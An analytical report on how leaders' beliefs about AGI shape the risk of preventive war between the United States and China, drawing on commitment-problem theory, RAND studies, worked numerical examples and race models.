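# Leaders' beliefs about AGI in estimates of great-power war risk

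## Why does preventive war turn on what leaders believe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. Companies in the United States and China are working towards AGI, and nobody knows how much power it would give the first state to have it. Scholars of international security have begun to ask whether the contest could end in war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues ask whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

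Much of the worry concerns a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the other side could no longer defend its vital interests. A government that expects its rival to gain one has a reason to act while it still can. A preventive attack is force, sabotage or a cyberattack that a state uses now because it expects to be worse off later. If the attack leads to war, the war is preventive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), gives an example of each. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, and its attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive. Similarly, a state that bombed a data centre to delay a rival's AGI would be making a preventive attack, even if it expected no attack from that rival for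 a decade.

An estimate of war risk gives the probability of war over a stated period and under stated conditions. An illustrative example is "a 5% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, if neither government agrees to limits on AI". The number means very little without the period, and if the conditions are missing, two analysts may not notice that they disagree about technology rather than war. Some published judgements express the probability in words. In RAND's study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge it "low in absolute terms", assuming that rapid progress towards AGI continues.

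What should go into such an estimate depends on why states fight preventive wars at all, which is less obvious than it looks.

### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

Two states that reach a settlement by fighting could in principle have agreed to the same settlement without fighting, and kept what the war destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this observation to test explanations of war between rational governments. An explanation has to show what stopped the governments from reaching that settlement peacefully, and many familiar explanations fail to do so.

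The usual explanation of preventive war fails because it does not account for why a declining state would refuse a deal. It holds that the declining state attacks because it would rather fight now than later, when it will be weaker. But the rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has every reason to offer its rival concessions now and promises about the future.

Fearon's answer is that the promises are worthless. This is the commitment problem: the inability of a rising state to bind itself not to use its future strength. No court or police force stands above the two governments. Once the rising state is strong it can demand better terms, and the other side, now weak, will do better to give way than to fight. Both governments can see this coming. Fearon illustrates it with 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked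 to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep such a promise, and Fearon thinks the deal was too plainly unenforceable to be worth proposing. (He does not claim that this logic produced the First World War by itself. On his reading it made Berlin much readier to run the risk.)

In this account, a declining state may attack even if it does not expect an invasion, because, in Fearon's phrase, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger. An attack over AGI might therefore be considered even by leaders who are quite sure that the rival will never attack them. They could still see a preventive attack as the lesser evil because of the terms that a rival with a decisive advantage could dictate.

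How big does the shift in power have to be? Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition. The state that is weak for the moment has to offer the strong one at least as much as the strong one could secure by fighting. It can hand over everything on the table today. Of tomorrow's stakes it can credibly promise only what will remain after it has taken what it could then win by force, since nobody will believe a promise to accept less than that. If the two amounts together fall short, the strong state fights while it is strong. Write M1 and M2 for what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting today, M1′ for what the rising state could secure tomorrow, B for everything there is to divide, now and later, and d for the weight of the future. War follows when

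d × M1′ − M1 > B − (M1 + M2).

The left side is the rising state's gain in power from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus that peace saves. If power shifts slowly, the left side stays small in every period and concessions can keep pace, but they cannot keep pace with a large, sudden shift.

Powell shows that preemptive attacks fit the same condition. A state that negotiates when it could have struck first gives the other side the chance to strike first, which is a sudden shift in power. Fearon's condition for preemptive war is that striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this condition has often held on its own, and thinks preventive motives are more common and more important than preemptive ones.

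The commitment problem therefore gives a leader a motive to attack when they expect a large, sudden shift in power. Two leaders looking at the same laboratories may disagree about whether AGI will cause one. If a leader thinks AGI is a general-purpose technology that will spread over decades, Powell's condition gives them little reason to attack. The motive is stronger for a leader who thinks the first state to cross a certain threshold will gain a decisive advantage within months.

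In the models of preventive war that Fearon and Powell use, neither side is mistaken about anything. Both know the current and future balance of power, yet war still breaks out, and Fearon remarks that this is partly because they agree. If error plays no part in the theory, why should an estimate of war risk consider what leaders believe?

A declining state weighs a war it could fight now against a future it can only forecast. Fearon and Powell assume that the forecast is correct, which is a sensible way to isolate the commitment problem. Without that assumption, the state makes the same comparison, but its choice depends on what its leaders believe will happen, even if they are wrong. Levy, who approaches preventive war historically, defines the preventive motivation as arising from leaders' perceptions that their state is losing ground and their fear of what follows. He expects the motivation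 to strengthen with leaders' expectations about how fast the state will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

Levy also mentions a case that actual shifts in power cannot explain. Before the war of 1870, France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about the effect of French army reforms. Each state can believe it is losing ground to the other, but on the same measure they cannot both be right.

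### A two-period case

A small calculation shows how much the case for preventive war depends on the forecast. The example is original to this report, with logic taken from Fearon and hypothetical numbers.

Two states divide something worth 1 today and something worth 1 again tomorrow. Tomorrow counts for d times as much as today. The declining state would win a war today with chance p. If it waits, its chance tomorrow will be p − D, where D is the fall in its power. War reduces its payoff by c, once, and the winner takes everything in both periods.

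If the declining state fights today, it can expect

p × (1 + d) − c.

If it waits, the most that the rival can give it today is everything, which is 1. Tomorrow the rival sets the terms, and offers just enough to make fighting pointless. That amount is the declining state's war value, p − D − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × (p − D − c).

Set the first expression above the second. The term d × p appears on both sides and drops out, and what remains is the condition for fighting now:

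d × D > (1 − p) + (1 − d) × c.

The left side is the loss of power, discounted because it comes in the future. The first term on the right is the most the rival can offer the declining state today beyond what that state would expect war to yield in the current period. The second is the small saving from delaying the cost of war by one period.

With p = 0.7, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 0.31, so the expected fall must exceed 0.31 / 0.9, or about 0.34. Suppose the rival's AGI, if it arrives, would cut the declining state's chance of winning by 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2. The expected fall is then 0.5 times the probability the leader gives to the AGI arriving.

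| Probability the leader gives to the fall | Expected fall | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, at best | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.32 | waits |
| 69% | 0.34 | 1.23 | 1.23 | indifferent |
| 80% | 0.40 | 1.23 | 1.18 | fights |

The leader at 80% attacks while the leader at 50% waits, even though both face the same rival with the same laboratories and intentions. A leader judges a preventive attack better than waiting when their level of belief is above the attack threshold, which here is about 69%.

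If the two states divided the stakes 70 to 30 in the declining state's favor in both periods, each would get what it could expect from a war without suffering the war's losses. But if AGI arrives, the declining state's expected value from war drops to 0.1, and a rival that promised it 0.7 of the stakes can cut its share to 0.1 without provoking a fight. If the declining state believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, the rival can still make up for this risk by handing over about 0.92 of today's stakes. At 80%, even all of today's stakes would leave the declining state 0.05 short of what it expects from fighting now.

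The single probability in the table combines two beliefs. The belief about progress is the probability a leader assigns to the rival reaching AGI first, or within a given time. The belief about stakes is the probability the leader assigns to AGI giving a decisive advantage to whoever has it first. If the large fall in power happens only when both beliefs are true, the leader multiplies the two probabilities. A leader who is 80% sure of each gets 64% and waits. The same leader attacks at 85% for each, because the product is then 72%.

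How far can one trust the 69%? As a number, hardly at all, and it's worth seeing why.

The attack threshold depends most on how far into the future the model runs. The two-period case has only one future period, so a large concession today can make up for much of what a state expects to lose later. Fearon's own model has no final period, and with the same numbers, its condition for war requires an expected fall in power of only about 0.034. That lowers the threshold from 69% to about 7%, because one period's concessions are small compared with a permanent loss of power. In a version closer to Powell's, war destroys a tenth of everything the two sides would ever have divided and the declining state makes the offers. The threshold is then about 31%.

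The result also depends on which state sets the terms later. The illustration follows Fearon in assuming that the rising state does. If the declining state could instead count on everything above what the rising state could take by force, and war also cost the rising state 0.1, waiting would be worth at least 1.27. In the two-period case, the declining state would then wait even if it were certain that its rival would get AGI.

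Doubling the cost of war, c, from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the threshold only from 69% to 71%, because a state that waits ends up with its war value, which already has the cost of war subtracted. Above 0.2, cost has a larger effect. A state that would lose more by fighting later than by giving up everything will give up everything, which limits how much it can lose by waiting. The threshold is about 92% at c = 0.3. Above 0.33 there is no threshold, and even a leader who is certain of the rival's AGI waits. A leader who expects a preventive attack to end in a nuclear exchange faces a cost above 0.33, while one who expects a deniable act of sabotage to pass without retaliation faces a cost far below it. These expectations are also beliefs, but about the cost of war rather than about AGI.

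The illustration also assumes that each state acts as a single mind and that the declining state has only the two options in the table. In one of Powell's models, both states, taken as wholes, would prefer a peaceful division to war, but the faction in power fights anyway because a victorious war improves its chances of staying in office. Levy points out that a declining state can also look for allies or try to reverse its decline from within. In an AGI race, the latter would mean speeding up its own programme, which many leaders would surely try before bombing anyone. Fearon notes that the rising state, too, may gain by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength if this spares it an attack. Each of these options would shrink D, so it would take a stronger belief to bring about a war.

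The numbers vary widely, but the qualitative result is more robust. Where a threshold exists, two leaders whose beliefs fall on opposite sides of it will act differently in the same circumstances.

### What drives the decision and what drives the outcome

Every quantity in the condition for war is the leader's own estimate: the chance of winning now, the fall to come, the cost. The rival's true capability enters the decision only through belief. It reaches the leader as intelligence reports, benchmark scores, boasts and rumours, and it has no other way in. A breakthrough that the leader never hears of cannot provoke an attack, and one that never happened can. (Game theorists have built models in which the shift in power is hidden from the state that has to decide.)

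Misperception, a gap between what a leader believes and what is true, can cause a war or prevent one. If the leader who believes the chance is 80% is wrong and it is really 20%, the war still happens, and the state fights for 1.23 when waiting could have brought it 1.45. If a leader instead believes the chance is 50% when it is really 80%, the leader waits. That mistake keeps the peace, although fighting would have served the state better by its own standards.

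Better information therefore does not always make war less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was not willing to satisfy, and war became more likely as its uncertainty shrank. An accurate view of a rival's AI programme would calm a leader who had overestimated it but alarm one who had not been paying attention.

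Leaders' beliefs matter much less once an attack begins. Whether bombs or malware stop an AI programme, and how long they delay it, depends on where the chips, the staff and the copies of the models actually are. Who wins a wider war, and with what losses, depends on the forces that actually exist. In the two-period case, a leader who believes p = 0.7 when the true value is 0.4 goes to war at the same level of alarm as before, expecting the war to be worth 1.23 when it is actually worth 0.66.

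Russia made a mistake of this kind before its war with Japan in 1904. In Fearon's account, Japan made repeated offers over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar and his advisers refused to compromise, largely because they believed Japan would not dare attack. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory added up to more than 1, so at least one estimate had to be wrong. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew what its untested army could do, but it could not convince Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and a convincing account of how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia's belief helped lead to the war, which Japan won because of its actual strength.

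An opponent's refusal to back down in a crisis is evidence that it may be stronger than leaders thought, but they do not seem to use it to correct such errors. Fearon found that leaders often revise their view of how determined an opponent is, but he looked for a leader who had concluded that a stubborn opponent must be stronger than expected and knew of no clear case. If leaders reasoned the same way in an AGI crisis, a false estimate of the rival's programme could survive until the attack.

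For AGI, the gap between what leaders expect a preventive attack to achieve and what it would achieve may be especially wide. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence in which each great power threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence on the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If this is right, most preventive attacks on an AI programme would fail. But this lowers the chance of an attack only to the extent that leaders believe it, since a leader who expects six well-placed strikes to succeed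 could still order them.

A model of war risk therefore needs both the leader's estimate of the rival's progress, to predict whether the leader attacks, and the rival's actual progress, to predict what the attack achieves. A model that uses one variable for both in effect assumes that leaders are never wrong. It also leaves out second-order beliefs, or what one leader thinks the other believes. These matter because a government that thinks its rival is close to the attack threshold may disperse its data centres or prepare to strike first.

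The estimate is a probability partly because the analyst does not know exactly what a leader believes. Erik Gartzke gave another reason in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999). He argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that sufficient conditions can only be stated in a way that leaves the outbreak of war partly random. In his view, explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Knowing more about chips or leaders would not remove this randomness, though knowing more about leaders would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

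An analyst who is unsure what a leader believes can misjudge the risk of war by averaging the possible beliefs, because the leader attacks only above a certain estimate of the chance of the fall. Suppose the analyst thinks the leader of the declining state is equally likely to put that chance at 50% or 80%. At the average of 65%, the leader in the two-period case waits, so the risk of war comes out as zero. Running the case separately for each belief gives a risk of one half, because the leader attacks only at 80%.

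## Which beliefs about AGI would make a preventive attack attractive?

In the two-period case, the choice between war and peace depended only on the probability the leader gave to a large fall in power. A real leader has to estimate that probability, and has to believe several other things before ordering an attack.

Burdette and Demelash built a framework for these beliefs. The later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of the preventive strategies available to the state, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Jack Clark, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in full in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (October 2025).

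### An attack takes more than fear of AGI

A leader who fears losing power has a motive to attack, but also has to think that an attack would work. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists the possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and the researchers and investors behind them. The methods include missiles, malware, assassination and sabotage that the victim may never notice. Having many possible targets helps the attacker if hitting one weak point is enough, but makes the task harder if the attack has to shut down a whole industry. An attack is also less attractive if the damage would not last. A leader who expects to delay the rival by only six months would be postponing the loss of power and giving the rival a grievance.

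Mueller notes that a low chance of success discourages an attack only if the attempt is expensive or risky. Bombing data centres would be expensive and could easily start a war. Planting malware involves little expense or risk, so a leader might try it even while expecting it to fail. A leader who thinks nobody will trace the attack also has little reason to fear retaliation. A state that is losing the race may not mind retaliation in kind, because if each side wrecks the other's AI sector, the leading state loses more.

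The last variable is whether the leader expects a stronger rival to attack or to make excessive demands without fighting. The British government would be unlikely to sabotage an American laboratory, however much power it expected AGI to bring, because it doesn't expect the United States to use that power against it. The two-period case leaves this variable out by assuming that the rival always presses its advantage to the limit. If the leader who puts the chance of the fall at 80% also sees an even chance that the rival would leave things as they are, the expected loss drops from 0.40 to 0.20. That is well below the 0.34 needed for war, so the leader waits.

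In another passage that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash describe leaders who hold four beliefs at once. These leaders think that AGI will shift power decisively and permanently, that the enemies who gain from it are committed to destroying them, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war that destroys them anyway. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack. A leader who lacks any one of these beliefs has a reason to wait, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely in absolute terms.

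### What the belief about stakes contains

Beliefs about AGI affect the appeal of a preventive attack mainly through the shift in power that leaders expect. Burdette and Demelash put the odds of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for the first mover. A leader can hold some of these four beliefs without the others.

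Mueller's earlier paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), sorts the claims of AGI's advocates into four hypothetical capabilities that might frighten a rival into a preventive attack. The first is military and cyber power against which other states cannot protect themselves. The second is a strategic defence that makes its owner invulnerable, especially to a large nuclear strike. The third is economic growth explosive enough to change the international distribution of power. The fourth is a set of tools for controlling information that could manipulate a rival's political system.

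These capabilities would alarm a rival to different degrees. Growth makes a state stronger only after it has turned the new wealth into factories, forces or influence. That takes years, during which a rival can copy the technology, find allies or bargain. A working shield against nuclear missiles would be more alarming, because it would take away the rival's last resort. It is less clear how alarming tools for information control would be. If they worked, a state could lose its ability to resist without losing a battle, and its leaders might not know that this had happened.

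The speed of the shift in power matters because, under Powell's condition for war, concessions can keep pace with a slow shift. On Clark's reading of the RAND study, states may feel they have time to catch up if AI diffuses slowly through the economy and the armed forces. Systems that improve themselves and quickly change the military balance would have the opposite effect. In 2025, Mueller assumed that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years after AGI's arrival to integrate it widely. A leader who shares that assumption can expect AGI to be powerful without seeing its arrival as an emergency.

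A state that reaches AGI a week before its rival gains very little if the rival's systems are nearly as good. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the size of the capability gap as what matters and questions whether crossing any threshold of superintelligence would be immediately decisive. A lead might be short-lived, because theft could close the gap quickly. Mueller also raises the possibility that China would be content to let American firms reach AGI first and then try to put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would be counterproductive, because it would damage the research that China's spies hoped to copy.

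Of the four parts, growth and military gain are partly alternatives, because either could produce a large shift in power. The shift must also be fast, and the lead must last. For example, a leader might give a 90% chance to a large shift by one route or the other, 90% to its being fast if it happens, and 90% to its lasting if it is fast. The belief about stakes is then 73%. If the same leader also gives 90% to the rival getting there first, the product is 66%, which is below the 69% attack threshold in the two-period case, so the leader waits. In the version with no final period, the threshold is about 7%, and a leader who is only 52% sure of every step attacks.

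An analyst who asks a leader about each part separately can badly misjudge how likely the leader thinks it is that all of them are true. Suppose interviews suggest that a leader gives 60% to each of three parts. The combined probability is 22% if the leader treats them as unrelated, but 60% if the leader has accepted or rejected a whole picture of AGI, so that all three are true or false together. Clark thinks the risk of conflict depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", which suggests that they judge the parts together. Analysts estimating war risk would learn more by asking leaders or their advisers how likely a fast shift is if a large one happens than by asking about speed in general.

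### Why a monopoly may be more dangerous to hold than to fear

After working through three scenarios for how preventive pressures might lead to war, Burdette and Demelash concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is surprising because in most discussions of an AGI race, the attacker is the state that is behind. Mueller agrees that a preventive attack could also appeal to a state that already has AGI and wants to keep its advantage.

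The asymmetry follows from their variables by the arithmetic of the two-period case, again with hypothetical numbers. The state with the AGI monopoly is the declining state here, since its power falls if the rival catches up. In this example, AGI gives it a 0.9 chance of winning a war today, which drops to 0.5 if the rival also gets AGI. The cost of war stays at 0.1 and the weight of the future at 0.9.

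| | Trying to prevent a monopoly | Trying to preserve one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war now | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Chance of winning once the rival has AGI | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Attack threshold | 69% | 31% |
| Cost of war above which it never attacks | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The holder has less to lose than the laggard (0.4 against 0.5) but attacks at a much lower level of belief, because the rival has little to offer it. Even if the rival conceded everything in dispute today, a state that expects to win nine wars out of ten would gain little over what it could take by force.

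Having AGI could itself make a preventive attack more attractive to a state. AGI might make the attack easier, for instance by finding weaknesses in the rival's networks that human hackers would miss. It would also change the evidence leaders have about the stakes, which they can only forecast before anyone has AGI. Leaders of a state that has it can see what it does, and if it does something extraordinary, they no longer have the doubts that would have held back an earlier leader.

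For the state that leads in AGI, a preventive attack is most tempting if its leader believes that the lead will be permanent if they act and temporary if they don't. A leader has no need to attack if they think the lead will last by itself or that the rival will catch up whatever happens. For the state that is behind, the reason to stop the rival grows stronger the longer it expects the rival's lead to last.

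All of this depends on AGI giving its holder something close to the 0.9 in the table. If AGI leaves the military balance roughly unchanged, the holder loses nothing when the rival catches up, so it has no such motive to attack. "More likely" compares two probabilities that Burdette and Demelash both consider small.

### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most developed argument that AGI would not change the military balance much, at least between nuclear powers. Since the 1950s, a state with a few well-hidden nuclear weapons has been able to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon takes this to be the essence of what scholars call the nuclear revolution. North Korea, with 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, would once have been helpless against a determined great power, but nobody can safely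 invade it today because it has nuclear weapons.

AGI could undo nuclear deterrence only by enabling either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon finds both very unlikely. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of hardware and software components have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse at full scale. Even a superintelligent planner would struggle to estimate the odds of success, and decoys could make the problem harder at little expense. A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might work for a while, but the attacker would have to follow it with a more permanent measure. The victim can also isolate critical systems from outside networks.

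A perfect defence seems even less plausible to Fearon. Missiles can change course at random, and not even a superintelligence can predict a random choice it cannot observe. If a shield stopped all missiles, a nuclear power could still smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities. He also passes on a suggestion that, if AI could track submarines in the open ocean, the United States, Russia and China could move theirs to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

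The argument also applies to the belief about economic stakes. If a rich state cannot conquer or easily coerce a poor nuclear one, explosive growth doesn't give the first mover a decisive advantage over the United States or China. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory and could matter in a fight over Taiwan. He worries more about terrorists with biological weapons and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

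Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar view from the history of conventional war. Opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist sometimes loses. Germany defeated France in 1940 through a gamble that could have ended in disaster if French and British generals had reacted faster. An AGI could have picked the best gamble, but that gamble could still have failed. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets.

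Fearon's case is strongest where it rests on things that intelligence cannot supply, such as a full rehearsal or knowledge of how a coin toss will land. It is weaker where it relies on the defender responding in time, and he acknowledges that delays could matter in conventional war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that people can judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They suggest that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to arguments of this type that if one may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. He argues that racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust their own government with it.

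### If the facts are reassuring and the leaders are not

Fearon's chapter is about what AGI could do. Mueller starts from the decision to attack. For the AI race to cause a war, he argues, something has to make leaders more interested in using force, and deterrence then has to fail, which happens when they judge that force is a good idea given what they believe about its consequences. The pace of progress and the real implications of reaching AGI matter less to this decision than what leaders expect them to be. The editors of the collection put the two chapters side by side and conclude that a leader's fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike is a technical fantasy. (Kreps, in the same volume, puts the greatest danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI.)

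Weisiger also expects military AI to be destabilising only if leaders accept inflated claims about how soon and how much it will matter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, likewise argues that the incentive for preventive war depends on whether states believe that AGI provides a decisive advantage.

Fearon and Mueller can both be right. If they are, a model of war risk cannot take its estimate of the stakes from Fearon or any other expert on what AGI can really do. An analyst who accepts Fearon's view and enters a small loss of power into the model will find almost no risk of preventive war, but leaders may not share that view. If Fearon is right, preventive attacks driven by fear of AGI come from leaders overestimating the stakes, and the case for modelling their beliefs is stronger than it would be if AGI really were decisive.

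If AGI cannot cancel nuclear deterrence, the victim of a preventive strike can still retaliate, and a conflict that began with sabotage could end very badly for both sides. Even a leader who expects nuclear weapons to become useless in three years has to consider that they work now. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. If a leader expects war to do enough harm, no level of alarm about AGI will lead to an attack. The danger therefore comes from a leader who fears the rival's future weapons but is not very worried about those it already has.

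Leaders' beliefs may also become more accurate over time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and thinks this will be plain enough to leaders to reduce any temptation to attack. He accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, so his optimism depends on leaders recognising this pattern. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading systems were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. A model that fixes each leader's belief at the start would miss both possibilities.

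### Should anyone tell the leaders?

If belief in AGI's power raises the risk of attack, then people who warn governments about AGI may be making war more likely. Drawing on the RAND study, Clark asks whether AI policy experts should explain to leaders how powerful the technology may become, or mostly avoid the subject and hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive. He expects most people to say that keeping leaders uninformed is crazy, but he doesn't think that settles the question.

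A little evidence supports his worry. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the United States government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This shows only that the belief pushes advice toward aggression, because an aggressive response need not be an attack and people in an exercise are not risking anyone's life.

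Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this may reduce the risk of preventive war. But the same complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, which the three authors consider a danger to human survival. Keeping leaders uninformed to prevent a war therefore means accepting a greater risk of losing control of AI, and an estimate that covers only war will make the policy look better than it is.

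Leaders may not stay ignorant of AGI's stakes, either. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about AI's prospects, to prepare for events that decision-makers could be forced to confront this decade. Leaders who learn of the stakes years in advance have time to speed up their state's own programme, protect its data centres or open talks. If they first take AGI seriously when a rival appears to be close, none of these options will be ready, and they may have to choose between a hasty attack and doing nothing.

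The dilemma also depends on what leaders are told. A leader would have to believe several claims before attacking, and "AGI is transformative" is only one of them. An honest briefing would include Fearon's reasons for thinking that nuclear deterrence will survive, the years that armies need to absorb new technology, and the poor prospects of stopping a large AI industry by force. If these points are correct, a well-informed leader could be less inclined to attack than one who has heard only the most dramatic claims. But experts disagree about them, and if AGI really would be fast and decisive, an accurate briefing would also alarm leaders.

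Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would want leaders to stay somewhat alarmed about superintelligence. Their scheme for keeping the peace through mutual threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, works only if governments take superintelligence seriously, since nobody would sabotage a project they thought harmless. Mazarr fears that in practice each side would watch the other's AI programme with near-paranoia and that misperception would become very likely.

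Mazarr proposes alternatives to attacking for informed leaders who fear AGI. The United States and China could formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and support that commitment with transparency and other confidence-building measures. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem alone, as one would expect from the commitment problem. His proposal therefore relies more on spending on resilience to make an attack pointless. This includes dispersing, hardening, and defending AI facilities, and preparing society to keep working through an attack.

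Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend something similar for the United States. They trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Their strategy is to make the American AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Such counters would give American leaders less reason to fear coming second. A hardened industry would also lead a rival to expect less from an attack.

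These replies weaken Clark's dilemma but don't remove it. Resilience costs money and can delay AI development, and Mueller notes that any delay seems more serious to someone who highly values getting AGI first. So a leader who believes strongly in the stakes has the most reason to protect the programme but is also the least willing to accept the delay. Dispersing data centres discourages an attack only if the rival knows about it, but Mazarr also suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, which could leave a nervous rival unsure how far the programme has got.

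## What do existing models of an AGI race assume that leaders know?

Most formal models of an AGI race assume that both governments have the same, correct picture of AGI. But leaders would have to hold a whole set of beliefs before attacking a rival's AI programme, and two governments could easily hold different ones. A formal model lists the players, the moves open to each, and the payoffs from every combination of moves. Its result is usually an equilibrium, a set of moves in which neither player would gain by changing only its own move. Beliefs are still present in these models, mostly implicit in a payoff or a probability, so an analyst can change one government's belief, keep the other's fixed and work out what happens.

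### A prize that both governments value alike

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice. Two countries, such as the United States and China, simultaneously choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country wins the race to AGI. The winner receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting a technology that its rival developed first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by an amount which I write as R, for risk.

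When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B).

If this gain is larger than R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline. If R is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria. Either both countries stay at the baseline, which is better for each, or both accelerate, and in both cases neither would want to change course alone.

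With hypothetical values of A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and R = 1, the gain from accelerating is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which exceeds R. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each.

Abraham and colleagues capture most of what leaders believe about AGI in A, which they define as an expected value adjusted for uncertainty. A leader who doubts that AGI will bring much advantage therefore has a smaller A. They describe the trade-off as one between perceived benefits and perceived risks, but they assume that both countries have the same information and therefore the same perceptions.

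The model also doesn't include a decision by either government to start a war. Conflict between great powers is one of the harms of accelerating that R covers, along with misuse and loss of control. An analyst could use the model to study when states will race, but would need something else to estimate the probability that a race leads to war.

### What happens when one government has doubts

Suppose Chinese leaders come to value being first at only 5, while American leaders still value it at 10 and nothing else changes. Each cell below lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, each calculated from that government's own beliefs.

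| | China at baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Before:** US at baseline | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Before:** US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **After:** US at baseline | 6, 3.5 | 3, 3.25 |
| **After:** US accelerates | 7, 1.75 | 5, 2.5 |

China used to prefer accelerating whatever the United States did, but now it would rather stay at the baseline if the United States does too (3.5 against 3.25). The equilibrium is the same, because the United States still accelerates in every case and China then does better by accelerating as well (2.5 against 1.75).

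Once the United States has accelerated, both countries bear R anyway, so China loses nothing more by joining in, and any prize for coming first, however small, is enough to make it do so. China would hold back only if it thought second place was at least as good as first, as it might if it expected to copy American work cheaply. Abraham and colleagues list a second-mover advantage of this kind among the extensions that would change the game.

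One government's doubt isn't enough to stop this race, but a change of belief in the other direction is enough to start it. If R rises to 3 and A returns to 10 for both countries, the game becomes a coordination game, and both can stay at the baseline and get 6 each. If Chinese leaders then decide that being first is worth 16, accelerating becomes their better move whatever the United States does. The United States would then get 1 by staying at the baseline and 3 by accelerating, so it accelerates too.

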